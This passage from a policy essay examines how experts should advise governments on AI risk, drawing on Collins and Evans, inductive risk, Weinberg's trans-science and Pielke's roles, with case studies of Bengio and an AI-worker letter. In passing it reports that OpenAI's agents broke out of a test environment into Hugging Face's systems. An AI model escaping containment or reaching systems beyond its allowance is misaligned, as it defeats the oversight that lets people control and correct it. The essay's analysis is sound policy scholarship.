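The other rows of the table are not quite comparable because, as the first row shows, the two documents define escaping control differently. OpenAI's agents did not escape control in the February sense, because people stopped them. They came much closer by the September definition, because nobody had reliably constrained them. A politician could cite the two documents to claim that scientists reversed themselves in seven months, although part of the change is in the definition.

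The rest of the change is real. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that a loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. They judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough and often lost track of what they were doing. In September Bengio named nearly the same three conditions and said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

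In February an Owl might reasonably have reported a majority view, perhaps even a firm consensus, that present systems posed no such risk. By the autumn, the claim had become an open dispute. The February grade would have honestly described what the experts thought when they gave their opinions, but it would have rested on evidence only up to December 2025. A minister who repeated it in October would have misinformed her parliament.

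Expert statements about AI and cybersecurity have also gone out of date quickly. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish without help. By the end of the year OpenAI had described its agents' breach of Hugging Face as autonomous. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Few government bodies say when expert advice should be considered out of date, and more of them should do so for advice on AI.

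An annual report is too slow for this, and grading every claim each month would exhaust the experts. The Owls could instead publish, with each grade, the observation that would overturn it. For the February view of loss of control, they might have written in one sentence that the grade would lapse if agents broke out of a test environment into somebody else's systems. A journalist who read about Hugging Face in July could then have seen that the grade no longer held, without waiting for the committee to meet.

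## Whether questions about AI risk can be answered without political judgement

To grade the claim that AI systems could escape human control, an Owl has to read "could" as meaning something like a chance large enough that governments should prepare for it. But people who test AI agents know no more than anyone else about how large that chance must be, so this seemingly technical claim includes a political judgement. Critics of Collins and Evans think the same is true of most expert findings that matter to policy.

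Collins and Evans present separating the technical and political phases as an aim, so evidence that scientists often fall short of it does not refute them. A critic has to show that nobody could come close to it, or that trying would make the advice worse. The main arguments concern who chooses the questions, how much evidence is enough, whether science can answer the questions at all, and what happens while people wait for an answer.

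### Who picks the questions

The framing argument runs like this:

1. Experts can assess an effect of a technology only after somebody has chosen to ask about it.
2. That choice depends on what people care about, which no evidence settles.
3. Governments present the experts' answers as pure science, so the public can't see the choice or contest it.
4. Therefore expert advice is political before any expert has looked at the evidence.

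Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, argues that Collins and Evans misread what the public objects to. They treat a clash between experts and citizens as a dispute about who knows enough to answer a question such as "what are the risks?" According to Wynne, people mostly object to somebody else deciding that risk is the question. Officials who call a disagreement over a new technology a "risk issue" imply that people care only about risk, so they have to conclude that anyone who still objects has misunderstood or rejected the science.

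Many Cumbrian sheep farmers believed that the nearby Sellafield plant had contributed to the contamination, while officials insisted that it had not. One farmer told Wynne that he was torn, because his brother and some neighbours worked at the plant and blaming it would threaten relationships he valued. Wynne argues that worries about risk are always also worries about the people and institutions one depends on. Better measurements of the fallout would have dealt with only part of this farmer's problem. Jasanoff's criticism of the 2002 paper, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), also concerned who frames the questions.

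"AI safety" is also a frame. Bengio and his contributors wrote in 2024 that they did not aim to assess all of AI's effects on society, including its benefits, and they left out how regulation might change the pace of development. A minister who relied on them would have learned much more about what could go wrong than about what she might lose by delaying. Someone who dislikes AI because a few companies own it, or because her employer uses it to watch her, could accept every estimate of catastrophic risk and still object to AI just as strongly.

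Wynne adds that priorities affect what counts as good evidence. A society that cared most about long-term sustainability might want comprehensive studies, even if they were less precise. Similarly, a government that cared most about how AI changes schools over ten years would need slow and untidy field research, whereas one that cared about cyberattacks could learn a good deal from a test that takes a day.

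Collins and Evans answer that framing belongs to the political phase, where everybody may speak. Caudill explains that they separate expertise from political rights partly to keep hidden political agendas out of public controversies. Wynne rejects their reply because he thinks that scientific and policy questions shape one another in practice, and that the public then hears the result as science, without being told what value commitments it contains.

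The reply still defeats the argument as it stands, because a political choice of question doesn't make the answer political. Testers checking whether a model can break into a company's network should find the same thing whether a minister or a citizens' assembly asked the question. But a government that commissions ten studies of AI catastrophe and none of its use in schools will have a distorted view of AI, even if every study is accurate. Advisers can reduce the distortion by stating who chose the questions and which ones they left out.

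Wynne is right, though, that framing continues after the experts start work. A team that tests whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory has to decide who counts as a novice, how long to give them, and what to compare the chatbots with. Weinel allows for this by letting those in the political phase send back a better question. With AI, the experts might need to go back to the politicians every few weeks, and few governments have anyone whose job is to answer them. Bengio's interim report included a modest version of this exchange, because the panel that governments had nominated helped shape its scope at the start. Citizens had a say only through the officials and professors their governments had picked.

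### How much evidence is enough

Scientists who draw conclusions from incomplete evidence may be wrong, and philosophers call this danger inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that managing it forces scientists to make moral judgements, and Heather Douglas has revived and improved the argument since 2000. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, sets it out carefully in order to refute it. In simplified form, it goes as follows:

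1. To advise a government, scientists must accept or reject plain claims, such as "dioxins cause cancer", on incomplete evidence.
2. To do so they must choose how large a chance of error to tolerate, and the choice affects the result.
3. Neither evidence nor logic fixes how large that chance should be.
4. Governments act on the result, so an error can do serious harm.
5. People who make a choice with such consequences, where the evidence leaves it open, ought to make it on moral grounds.
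6. Therefore scientists ought to use moral judgement in reaching their findings.

Rudner himself concluded that scientists cannot avoid making moral judgements. Betz doubts this, because a scientist could choose between error rates by rolling a die, and it isn't clear which moral view she would be taking. Douglas's version, given above, survives this objection, since rolling a die over dioxins would be irresponsible. Wrongly calling dioxins highly carcinogenic would lead regulators to shut down useful businesses, while wrongly clearing them would leave the public exposed. Scientists also face these choices long before the final verdict, for instance when they interpret ambiguous data or decide whether to assume that there is a safe dose.

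The same reasoning applies to the sentence "this model is safe". Suppose everybody accepts testers' estimate that a new AI model has a 2 percent chance of leading to a disaster. If the company withholds a harmless model, society loses benefits worth $100 million. The loss from releasing a dangerous model depends on the kind of disaster, which might be a wave of fraud that costs $1 billion or an epidemic that costs $100 billion.

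| | Danger is fraud ($1 billion) | Danger is an epidemic ($100 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from release | 2% of $1 billion = $20 million | 2% of $100 billion = $2 billion |
| Average loss from withholding | 98% of $100 million = $98 million | 98% of $100 million = $98 million |
| Cheaper choice | Release | Withhold |

So the same 2 percent risk justifies accepting "this model is safe" in the fraud case and rejecting it in the epidemic case. If B is the benefit lost by withholding a harmless model and L is the loss from a disaster, releasing the model gives a lower average loss whenever the probability of disaster is below B / (B + L). This limit is about 9 percent for the fraud and 0.1 percent for the epidemic. Testers who simply announce that a model with a 2 percent risk is safe imply, perhaps without having thought about it, that a disaster would be less than 49 times as bad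 as losing the benefits. The rule also assumes that people want the lowest average loss, and a society that especially feared epidemics would set a lower limit for them.

The limit also depends on who pays. Suppose the company gets the whole $100 million but would have to compensate victims for only $1 billion of an epidemic's cost. The epidemic would then count the same as the fraud in the company's accounts, and its managers could sincerely call the model safe even though the public had good reason to refuse it.

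AI developers seldom explain where their risk limits come from. For example, some companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The physicist Alvin Weinberg pointed out in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that no finite experiment can prove anything totally harmless. Taken literally, then, "cannot rule out" is true of every model, including those that companies release without extra safeguards. The statement is informative only if the company means that its tests left the chance of harm above some limit, and then readers need to know the limit. A company that adds safeguards on these grounds has put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model is harmless. If it had put the burden on those who think the model is dangerous, it could have described the same results as "no evidence of danger".

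Some laws leave a similar gap. Jackson and colleagues describe a California law, SB 53, that requires developers to assess risks that could "plausibly contribute" to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The legislators decided how bad the outcome has to be, which was properly their job. But by Jackson and colleagues' summary, nobody has decided how probable it must be to count as plausible, so each developer has to choose a figure or do without one. The companies' own safety frameworks have the same weakness when they refer to "meaningful uplift" for weapon makers without defining how much help is meaningful.

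### Hedged findings and disputed probabilities

Betz thinks the argument from inductive risk would be convincing if its first premise were true, but he denies that premise. Scientists who advise governments don't have to accept or reject plain claims, he argues, because they can report hedged ones. They can give a range instead of a single value, run the analysis with several models, or show how the result changes with the error rate. They can also say that something is possible, or that it follows from certain assumptions. That leaves politicians to decide how much risk to run.

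Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells ministers that she can't forecast the effects of their options. She can list some possible consequences of option A but can't exclude others. For option B, she can reliably exclude certain outcomes, but a broad range remains. She says it isn't up to scientists to reduce this uncertainty arbitrarily, and that elected officials should decide how cautious to be. Betz's real example is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, a process is poorly understood and authors should say so. In the highest, they know enough to give a full probability distribution. On his reading, authors who can't agree on a range should give only an order of magnitude.

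In the example of the AI model, testers would report 2 percent and the minister would judge how bad each outcome would be, so nobody in the technical phase would need an opinion about how bad an epidemic is. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in the 1950s by denying that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and Hatchwell offers a new defence of that reply in *Individual values and inductive risk*. Betz differs from Jeffrey in allowing scientists to express uncertainty without probabilities, which is important for AI because agreed probabilities are rare there.

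Douglas anticipated the appeal to hedging. A scientist who says that the risk is 2 percent might be wrong, and has to decide whether the figure is accurate enough to report. Douglas counts this as a moral judgement too, because it depends on how much an error would matter. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as the facts that governments already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic or coal burns. In the extreme case they can say that they don't know, and a full statement of ignorance is itself well supported. Some doubt remains, but it is the kind that also applies to whether coal burns, and ministers can ignore it.

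This works while the experts agree on how uncertain they are. Suppose half of the testers put the chance of disaster at 0.05 percent, half put it at 10 percent, and neither group can persuade the other. An honest report gives both figures. Even if the minister knows all the costs, she can't tell which choice is better, because the limits of 9 percent and 0.1 percent both fall between the two estimates. She needs a rule for dealing with disagreement. If she uses the higher estimate, she will withhold the model whichever disaster she fears. If she uses the lower one, she will release it in both cases. If she averages them, she gets about 5 percent, so she will release the model if she fears fraud and withhold it if she fears an epidemic.

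Advisers who average expert estimates before reporting them make part of the decision for the person they advise. They may not notice, because an average looks like a neutral summary. An organisation that publishes only the median answer to a survey does much the same.

Reporting both figures avoids this, and it is close to what the Owls would do. The claim that half of the testers say 0.05 percent and half say 10 percent is about the testers, and a committee could establish it far more securely than either estimate. So reporting on experts, as the Owls do, is a form of hedging, and Betz's reply protects most of their work, but not their choice of whom to count. If they dismissed the 10 percent group as fringe, the minister would see only 0.05 percent and release the model. Collins and Evans would have the Owls judge that group by its experience and conduct, without considering the consequences.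 Douglas could object that excluding a group by mistake may lead to deaths. The Owls can reduce this problem by publishing the result with and without the disputed group, as they could with fingerprint examiners.

Jackson and colleagues report that AI experts disagree about how to represent the route from an AI capability to a disaster, as well as about the probabilities along it. They also find that most current risk models treat the steps of the route as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose an attacker has to complete three steps and has a 10 percent chance at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.1 percent. If one skill decides them all, so that anyone who completes the first completes the rest, the chance is 10 percent. Analysts could report both results in this case, but a model with ten parameters has forty-five pairs that might be connected,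 and nobody can report every combination.

Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to find every uncertainty, but says they can still aim for the ideal. A more practical difficulty is that a finding can be secure but useless. A minister told that the risk is between negligible and one in ten has learned very little. Betz mentions the complaint that careful advice may lead to worse decisions, or that ministers may ignore it. He finds that the people who make this complaint give no detailed evidence, but he takes it seriously and wants more research.

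Hedged findings are most useful when the whole range falls on one side of the limit. If the testers' estimates for the epidemic ran from 1 to 10 percent, all of them would be far above the 0.1 percent limit, and the minister would know that withholding the model was the cheaper choice even if the testers still disagreed. Politicians therefore have a good reason to state their limit in advance, as Weinel wants them to do with the cut-off for certainty. The experts could then tell them whether the disagreement affects the decision.

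### Questions that science cannot answer

Weinberg's main subject in 1972 was questions he called trans-scientific, which are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science can't answer. One example was the effect of weak radiation on mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems of X-rays should raise the mutation rate by half a percent. To check this directly at the usual 95 percent confidence level, an experimenter would need about eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor, which engineers put at about one in ten million per reactor per year. To measure it, somebody would have to build perhaps a thousand reactors and run them for ten thousand years.

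A critic of the two phases can use such cases as follows:

1. A technical phase is useful only for questions that science can answer.
2. Policy on new technology often depends on factual questions that science can't answer in practice.
3. On those questions, an expert's opinion lacks the weight that strong evidence would give it.
4. Therefore the technical phase has nothing to contribute where politicians most need help.

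Several questions about AI fit the second premise at least as well as reactors do. Engineers calculated the reactor figure from statistics on how often components failed and from accident trees, diagrams that show how one component's failure might lead to others. Weinberg worried that nobody could prove the trees included every way a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from a large American study of this kind, published in 1975, but they point out that the method assumes analysts can identify the failures in advance. This assumption is much harder to defend for AI systems, which work in open-ended settings. Some AI outcomes also depend on what a few individuals will do, which Weinberg thought social science could never predict well. His example was President Kennedy having to guess how Khrushchev would behave during the Cuban missile crisis.

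Weinberg would not accept the conclusion. He thought scientists should say where science ends, but that they were bad at it. In a bitter dispute about low-level radiation, for example, neither side was quite willing to admit that the question was unresolvable. He also divided apparently hopeless questions into parts. Experts agreed that if every safety rod in a certain kind of reactor failed at the moment the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless engineers had added other protection. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, which is a trans-scientific question.

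Questions about AI agents divide in the same way. Security engineers can find out what an agent could reach if it got out of its test environment, and which protections would stop it. They can't measure how often a future agent will try to get out. A minister who receives the first answer, and is told plainly that nobody has the second, knows more than she would from a single guess that combined them. So the technical phase still contributes something, and premise 1 is false.

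It is also easy to put too many questions in Weinberg's class. A letter to the journal *Minerva* about his article, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, distinguishes questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet, and criticises his examples for mixing the two. Science can't yet say whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory, but a larger trial would go a long way towards settling it. An adviser who calls that question unanswerable gives a government an excuse not to pay for the trial. Science can probably never establish the chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI, because nobody can repeat the relevant century to see how often it happens.

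For the questions that remained unanswerable, Weinberg recommended public debate and hearings in which opponents question each other. He partly credited public argument for the many layers of safety systems in American reactors. Soviet engineers, who faced no such argument, had until recently built one type of reactor without a containment shell. He also suggested changing the technology so that an unanswerable question matters less. Regulators and scientists had argued over how much radiation was safe near a reactor, but the dispute faded once engineers could cut emissions to a hundredth of the original limit or less. Similarly, isolating AI agents properly would make it less important to estimate what they might do.

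### When everyone affected checks the evidence

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz thought that Weinberg had not gone far enough, because the problems he imagined differed from ordinary applied science only in scale or feasibility. Their *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) describes issues in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They call work on such issues post-normal science, in contrast to Thomas Kuhn's normal science, the routine solving of puzzles within an accepted theory. The description fits AI well, although they had environmental risks in mind. Funtowicz (2021) still used the same four conditions in a short guide to the idea.

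They sort problems by how uncertain the facts are and how much is at stake. When both are low, applied science is enough. When either is moderate, a problem needs professional judgement, such as a surgeon's or an engineer's. When either is very high, they argue as follows:

1. Experts on such issues can't test their work in the usual ways, so they can't guarantee its quality by themselves.
2. People whose lives the issue affects notice problems and know local facts that the experts miss.
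3. Therefore everybody with a stake should help to check the evidence, as what they call an extended peer community.
4. A phase reserved for experts would exclude them, so it would produce worse evidence.

The first premise is quite plausible for AI. Funtowicz and Ravetz criticise computer models that use experts' guesses as inputs and can be checked only against other untestable models. Jackson and colleagues describe a method of modelling AI risk whose developers have also experimented with using language models in place of experts.

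For the second premise, Funtowicz and Ravetz cite Lyme disease, a tick-borne illness. Local citizens were the first to see a pattern in its vague symptoms. Collins and Evans can fully accept this example, because people who have watched an illness closely in their own town have relevant experience, just as the sheep farmers did. Collins and Evans would admit these citizens to the technical phase as experts, but would not admit people only because they have something at stake.

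The difference between having a stake and having experience matters for AI because the companies that sell it have the largest stakes. An investor who could lose a fortune has an interest in the quality of a safety test, but no knowledge that would improve it. A translator who corrects machine output every day may know more about its errors than the people who built the system, whether or not her job is in danger. Funtowicz and Ravetz answer the charge that affected people are biased by saying that experts are biased too, often without realising it. That is a reason to include people who will catch the experts' mistakes, and experience is a better guide to who can do that than having a stake. Funtowicz and Ravetz are right that everyone affected should have a say in the political question of how much risk to accept, and Collins and Evans agree.

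Their system for labelling numbers could also help Betz's frank scientist. An adviser would report a figure's spread, how reliable it is and where it came from, which they call its pedigree. Readers could then tell a 2 percent estimate that testers got from a controlled trial from one they reached by a show of hands.

### Waiting as a decision

The argument from time is about the order of the phases:

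1. If the phases are separate, experts must finish before politicians decide.
2. On a fast-moving subject, experts don't finish in time.
3. Waiting for them has consequences of its own, so it is a decision.
4. Therefore the political decision has already begun while the experts are still at work, and one phase can't follow the other.

Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of sea-level rise. Cities would need to start rebuilding and moving people long before anyone knew how far the sea would rise, so waiting for all the facts "would be another form of imprudence". The risk of waiting too long is also one side of the evidence dilemma for AI.

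The Third Wave addressed this difficulty from the start. Collins and Evans wrote that politicians who choose their experts before a dispute is settled are "making history rather than reflecting on it".

The first premise is false because the technical phase ends when the advisers report, which can be long before the scientists agree. An Owl could tell a minister on any day that the specialists have reached no consensus, and she could then act on that information. She may not pretend that the answer is yes or no. The phases can follow one another within a week and start again the week after.

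The argument still shows that somebody has to choose when the report is due, and this should be the politicians. Experts who control the timetable can delay a decision by asking for more research, and companies can delay it by testing slowly. Politicians can also set the deadline too early. Weinberg describes a dispute over the emergency cooling of reactors that experiments could have settled, and he feared that pressure at public hearings would force a wrong decision first. A company that wants to release a model next month puts testers under similar pressure.

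Experts can help a minister decide when to act. They may know how long a better study would take and whether a mistake could be undone. A company that postpones a release can go ahead later, but if it publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), nobody can recall them. Experts who report "no consensus" should therefore also tell the minister when that might change and what she could no longer reverse by then. She must decide for herself whether the delay is worth it.

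### Which questions about AI separate

Questions about past events, and about what a system does under fixed conditions, can be answered largely without political judgement, though politics decides whether anyone asks them. Examples are whether OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems and whether a particular model can complete one of AISI's cyber ranges. The evidence for a clear result can be strong enough to meet any reasonable standard of proof, however serious the advisers think an error would be. The same is often true of questions about what would happen if a given safeguard failed, because engineers can switch it off and observe the result.

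Other questions, such as whether current models materially help novices make biological weapons or whether AI is reducing the number of jobs for young writers, can be only partly separated from political judgement. Experts can give ranges and describe their disagreements, and most of that work follows scientific norms. But somebody has to decide how much help is material, or how large a fall in jobs deserves a response. If politicians decide this first, they get an answer they can use; otherwise the experts will set the threshold themselves, probably without saying so.

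"Is this model safe?" cannot be separated from political judgement in that form. Neither can the question of whether the chance of losing control of AI is large enough to prepare for, since the answer depends on a view of how much safety is worth. In both cases advisers should send the question back and ask for a risk limit. "Is the chance of a disaster costing $100 billion below 0.1 percent?" can be partly separated from political judgement, although the answer may well be that nobody knows.

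A further problem with forecasting how dangerous AI will become is that the danger depends partly on what governments do. An adviser who gives a government the overall chance of losing control of AI by 2040 has to guess what that government will do, and the government will then base its decision partly on the adviser's estimate. Ministers can avoid this circularity by asking for conditional forecasts, such as one that assumes no new rules and another that assumes the rules they are considering.

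## Advisers who campaign and governments that receive their advice

A minister who asks for conditional forecasts keeps the choice of rules for herself. But many of the experts who could provide them have already said publicly which rules she should choose, and some work for the companies she would be regulating. Whether this arrangement works depends on how the experts manage these other roles and on what governments do with the advice.

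### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke Jr., an American scholar of science policy, has the best-known vocabulary for this. Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, argues that scientists can choose whether and how to engage in politics, and that their choices have consequences for science and for society. He describes four roles. Suppose a minister is deciding whether companies may publish the weights of a powerful AI model:

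- A pure scientist studies how such models work and takes no interest in her decision.
- A science arbiter answers her factual questions, such as whether people who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow her choice, often to a single option, and might tell her to ban publication.
- An honest broker clarifies or widens her choice. He might point out that she could also delay publication for a year, or allow it only for weaker models, and explain what would probably follow from each.

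Pielke's roles depend on two distinctions. The first is between two views of democracy. According to a review in American Scientist, Pielke names one after James Madison, for whom experts compete like any other interest group, and the other after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, for whom experts set out options and the public chooses. The second is whether scientists help policy just by adding to knowledge or have to engage with the particular decision. An honest broker, for example, follows Schattschneider and engages with the decision.

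In a later essay, also titled *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show people where they could go without telling them where they should. He doubts that pure scientists exist, because whoever pays for research expects it to be useful. He thinks all four roles have a place in a democracy, and he calls advocacy noble. He objects to a fifth type, the stealth issue advocate, who campaigns while claiming only to report the science. Collins and Evans would call this hidden extrinsic politics.

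The Owls would be science arbiters whose subject is other scientists. Honest brokers fit the two phases less well, because somebody has to decide which options are worth listing. According to *Devaluing Science* in The New Atlantis, Pielke also expects an honest broker to have no stake in the outcome, which few AI experts could claim. He thinks committees should do both the arbitrating and the brokering, since any one person has biases and rarely knows everything that matters.

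### Bengio's public positions

Yoshua Bengio leads two such committees, the UN panel and the group that writes the International AI Safety Report, and neither is supposed to recommend policies. He also campaigns, and in 2025 he signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on risks from AI and other technologies. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that stays in place until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

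If a government adopted that ban, somebody would have to report whether scientists had reached the consensus, and officials would naturally turn to the two bodies Bengio leads. He would then help judge whether a ban he had asked for should end. No government has adopted it, but his roles can conflict in this way even if he is honest in each.

Bengio is not a stealth advocate, because he signs his name to his opinions. The boundary between advice and advocacy is harder to see when he speaks as co-chair of the UN panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's press release, in which he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but as Weinberg pointed out, no experiment can prove anything totally harmless. A delegate can't learn from Bengio's statement whether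 the chance of such harm is one in ten or one in a million.

His co-chair, Maria Ressa, went further, saying that if the world stays on its present course, "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises". She made this prediction without qualification, although the panel's members had listed AI's effect on whole economies among the subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions. Most delegates will have read the quotations but not the list.

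### Whether campaigning compromises the advice

One argument against campaigning is that it may bias the adviser's judgement. The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final say on its wording, and a chair who has called for a ban may, without noticing, find evidence of danger a little more convincing than other people would. Another argument is that a politician who dislikes Bengio's policies can use them as an excuse to dismiss findings that a hundred other people helped to write.

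Pielke has already accused the climate panel of "stealth issue advocacy", according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. He also thinks that authoritative scientific bodies have sometimes risked their legitimacy by becoming advocates, including during the COVID-19 pandemic.

On the other side, the Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* acknowledges that scientists can lose authority by being politically visible, but raises the question of whether those who think inaction endangers society have a moral duty to promote a policy. Bengio has said that humanity is "losing control" of AI. It would be strange, and probably wrong, for someone who believed that to keep quiet in order to look neutral. Collins and Evans don't ask scientists to keep quiet, since they regard them as citizens as well as experts.

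If he stayed silent, he would still hold the same views when he settled the wording, and readers would no longer know to allow for them. A rule against appointing anyone who had taken a position would favour people who had hardly thought about AI risk or who hid what they thought.

So the case for speaking out seems stronger, but that doesn't mean a campaigner should also have the last word on how a report describes a dispute he has taken a side in. The governments behind the report could keep Bengio, appoint a second chair who has publicly argued the opposite, and print both versions of any sentence the two can't agree on. The UN panel has two chairs, but Ressa is at least as alarmed as Bengio, so sceptics have little reason to feel represented.

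### The paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Bengio and 21 co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. His co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and university researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. Another co-author, the economist Anton Korinek, gives both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as his employers.

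They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress so fast that it compresses years of advances into months or less. Better AI systems would do more and better research, which would produce still better systems. This process could slow because good ideas become harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a new model can take three months or more.

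The most developed part of their argument is about whether ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the quality of AI software, A, doubles the effective workforce. Then A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

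Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. On these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent trends suggest, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

They acknowledge how uncertain this is. The 90 percent ranges for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would fade. The estimates come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Other omissions could mean that the true value is higher. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that experiments run short of computing power, and they call the evidence on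 this mixed. On the scale used earlier for the four claims, "automating AI research will cause an intelligence explosion" would be an open dispute at best.

The policy part is much firmer. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to act "urgently" to see what is happening inside AI companies, to develop ways of slowing or limiting automated research, and to prepare society for the effects. They justify the urgency by the size of the stakes. This justification depends on how much weight a small or unknown chance of disaster should get against the drawbacks of delay, and evidence about r can't settle that judgement.

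In Pielke's terms, they are arbiters in one half of the paper and advocates in the other, and they say openly where they are advocating. They also act partly as honest brokers, offering many of their proposals as options for policymakers to "consider" and warning that a government could use a power to slow AI research against every company except one it favours. A minister could accept the section on evidence and reject the section on policy, as should be possible with a document that mixes the phases.

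The 22 authors, though, presumably joined because they found the possibility serious, and researchers who think it far-fetched had no reason to take part. The list of names is therefore not a measure of agreement among researchers. Interviewers who asked 25 leading researchers about the possibility found them divided.

### The letter from company employees

Two months earlier, employees of the main AI companies had published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the full text and a count of 1,224 signatories. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities growing faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately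 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that each company fears slowing down alone would let less cautious rivals get ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is named after the game theory example in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company in this position needs a rule that binds everyone and a way to check that the others obey it.

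The signatories are open advocates, but their advocacy is close to brokering, because these tools would give a government more choices than it has now. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could still sign, so the letter, like the 2023 statement on extinction, is weak evidence of how dangerous the signatories think AI is.

People soon described the letter as a consensus. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed it, was glad that the idea was "consensus across labs". Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, told Nolan that the "strong consensus" was a warning. A count that thezvi reproduces, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, gives a different impression:

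| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Those staff include people in sales and accounts, so the share of researchers who signed must be higher. The letter had also been public for only a day. Many senior scientists signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But nobody knows what the people who didn't sign think, and an Owl would have asked them.

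Critics of the letter also misdescribe expert opinion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the signatories understated the danger, wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has "a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization". Both groups exist, but about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of such a disaster below 10 percent. By describing only a worried camp and a nearly certain one, Soares leaves out the researchers who put the chance close to zero.

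### Evidence that stays inside the companies

Company scientists have evidence that nobody else can see, a problem that Pielke's roles don't cover. Chan and colleagues say that much of the data needed to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely exists only within AI companies, which use their newest systems internally first. For example, to estimate r properly, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Existing reporting laws either don't cover internal use adequately or don't specify what companies must measure.

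Companies publish some figures voluntarily. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code, and that the share of research work they completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August. Chan and colleagues rely on these figures, as anyone writing on the subject must. If every expert relies on figures that a few companies chose to release, even a firm consensus would be weak support for a policy.

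The companies themselves may not know enough. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If the agents had reached only OpenAI's systems, outside experts might have heard about it much later or not at all.

Employment also affects what people say, though it is hard to tell in which direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* advises readers to be skeptical of company insiders' predictions, since companies gain from hype. An employee who says that AI will soon be overwhelmingly powerful is also advertising the product. But an employee who says that the company's systems may escape control is inviting regulation, which investors may not welcome. A suspicious reader can find a motive for either statement, so motives are a poor guide to which is true.

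Leaving out everyone with company ties would be worse. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He said so while announcing that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, but joining did not change what he knew. His change of mind is more informative than another warning from someone who has always been worried, and a committee that tracked opinion could record it.

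The Owls could interview company researchers in confidence and report their answers separately from those of academics. Some company researchers would want the confidentiality. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the letter's signatures on the day of publication. In that copy, 267 of 1,134 people had signed anonymously, though they may have had reasons other than fear of their employers, two of which supported the letter.

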